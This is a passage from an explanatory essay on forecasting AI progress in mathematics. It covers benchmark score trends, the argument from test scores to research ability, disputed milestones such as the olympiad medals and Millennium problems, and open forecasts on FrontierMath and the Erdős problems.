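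MATH fits this explanation less well, because at least one person told its creators that it was pointless to release a test so far beyond what models could do. Progress on some tests was slow. For example, Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated AI on a set of images altered to fool it. If we collect only examples like LAMBADA, we will conclude that AI masters every test within a year or two.

### From a score to research

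A forecaster who gets the scores right still has to explain what they imply about mathematical research. The argument usually goes something like this:

1. By a certain date, AI will score as well as research mathematicians on a test of research-like problems.
2. A system that can solve such problems can do the central part of research, which is proving new theorems.
3. The rest of the work, such as choosing questions and explaining results, will not hold AI up for long.
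4. So AI will do research at a human level at around that date.

The record above bears only on the first step. Among the survey's respondents, those who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 forecast scores about as well as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project writes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that AI is on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. But respondents with later dates could say the same about theirs, because two people can agree on every future score and still disagree by decades about when AI will outdo people at every task.

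After the 2025 olympiad, Daniel Litt objected to the second step, contrasting the time contestants spend on a problem with the months or years that research takes. Willison quotes him listing obstacles that include long-term planning, consistency, a lack of training data and unclear rewards, meaning that nobody can easily tell the model how well it is doing. Litt also said that some or all of these might be solved soon, and for proofs that largely happened. A year later, two AI systems proved within 24 hours a theorem that had taken its authors months, so length alone was evidently less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

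The problem of unclear rewards is harder to dismiss. A computer can check a proof in Lean, and a developer can use the result to train a model. A computer can't check in the same way whether a conjecture is interesting or whether a definition will still be useful in ten years. If training depends on clear rewards, progress on proofs gives little reason to expect equally fast progress on finding good conjectures and definitions.

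Forecasters disagreed in the same way about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In 2025, experts who thought AI would soon help solve one pointed to the olympiad gold medals and FrontierMath. Those who thought it wouldn't replied that an olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. One of them cited the institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The optimists were right that AI would soon help solve one of the problems, but a mathematician supplied the starting point and a key idea, so the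 proof supports step 2 more than step 3.

How much step 3 matters depends on how mathematicians spend their time. Suppose Ana, the doctoral student from the first section, spends 60% of a project looking for proofs and 40% choosing the question, reading and writing. If AI finds every proof instantly, she can finish the project in 40% of the time, or 2.5 times as fast. But AI would already score 100% on a test of proofs, and we couldn't use the trend in its scores to predict when it could take over the remaining 40% of her work.

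Some people set the bar for "human level" too high. A critic of Finnveden's essay proposed searching for questions that people can answer and AI can't. Finnveden replied that people and machines are built so differently that machines are bound to be better at some things and worse at others. He expected that by the time AI is better than people at everything, it will be vastly better at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but he thought that a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Someone who waited for computers to be better in every position would have dated their victory over people at least 20 years too late. The same could happen in mathematics if we wait for AI to write as well as the best expositors before admitting that it proves theorems better than anyone.

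Forecasters can say explicitly how far a milestone should move their forecasts. When Christiano recorded his bet, he wrote that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. So he would have counted the medal as real evidence for step 4, but far from proof. Few people who now cite the medal have said what they would have concluded if AI had failed to win it.

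### Forecasts that are still open

Forecasts with a clear mathematical outcome have become scarce because AI has already reached most of the milestones people chose. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of being able, by the end of the year, to write from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

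By August, AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra announced that her prediction had failed. Several people objected that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She agreed that this made the outcome ambiguous, and thought that the strict version might hold through the end of the year because AI still wrote so badly. She had been thinking mostly about the mathematics when she made the prediction. A clearer version would specify which journals count, whether one of them has to accept the paper, and how much a person may edit it.

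Cotra also predicted an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169 for the end of 2026, which she took to imply about 85% on FrontierMath's first three tiers. She expected the actual score to be closer to 80% because progress tends to slow near the top. GPT-6 Astra's index was 166 in September, close to her forecast, but FrontierMath scores near 90% have already exceeded the score she expected. The corrections to the test make it hard to say how much of that excess is due to better mathematics.

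The Erdős problems would be better for the next forecast, because the list is fixed, each attempt has a set budget, and Lean checks the answers. Astra solved two of the 68 problems around September 2026. One score doesn't give a trend, so a forecaster has to take a rate of progress from another test. If the log-odds rose as fast as they did on the original Tier 4, AI would solve half of the problems about 12 months later, in September 2027. The same calculation would give nearly 15 months if Astra had solved one problem, and less than 10 months if it had solved four.

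The borrowed rate is probably too high. Known ideas were enough for every Tier 4 problem, but some of the Erdős problems may need methods that don't exist yet. The score could rise quickly as AI solves the problems that existing methods can reach, then stall for years. It might not stall, since AI has already solved other Erdős problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. We can't settle this by fitting a curve to Tier 4, because it requires a judgement about the mathematics.
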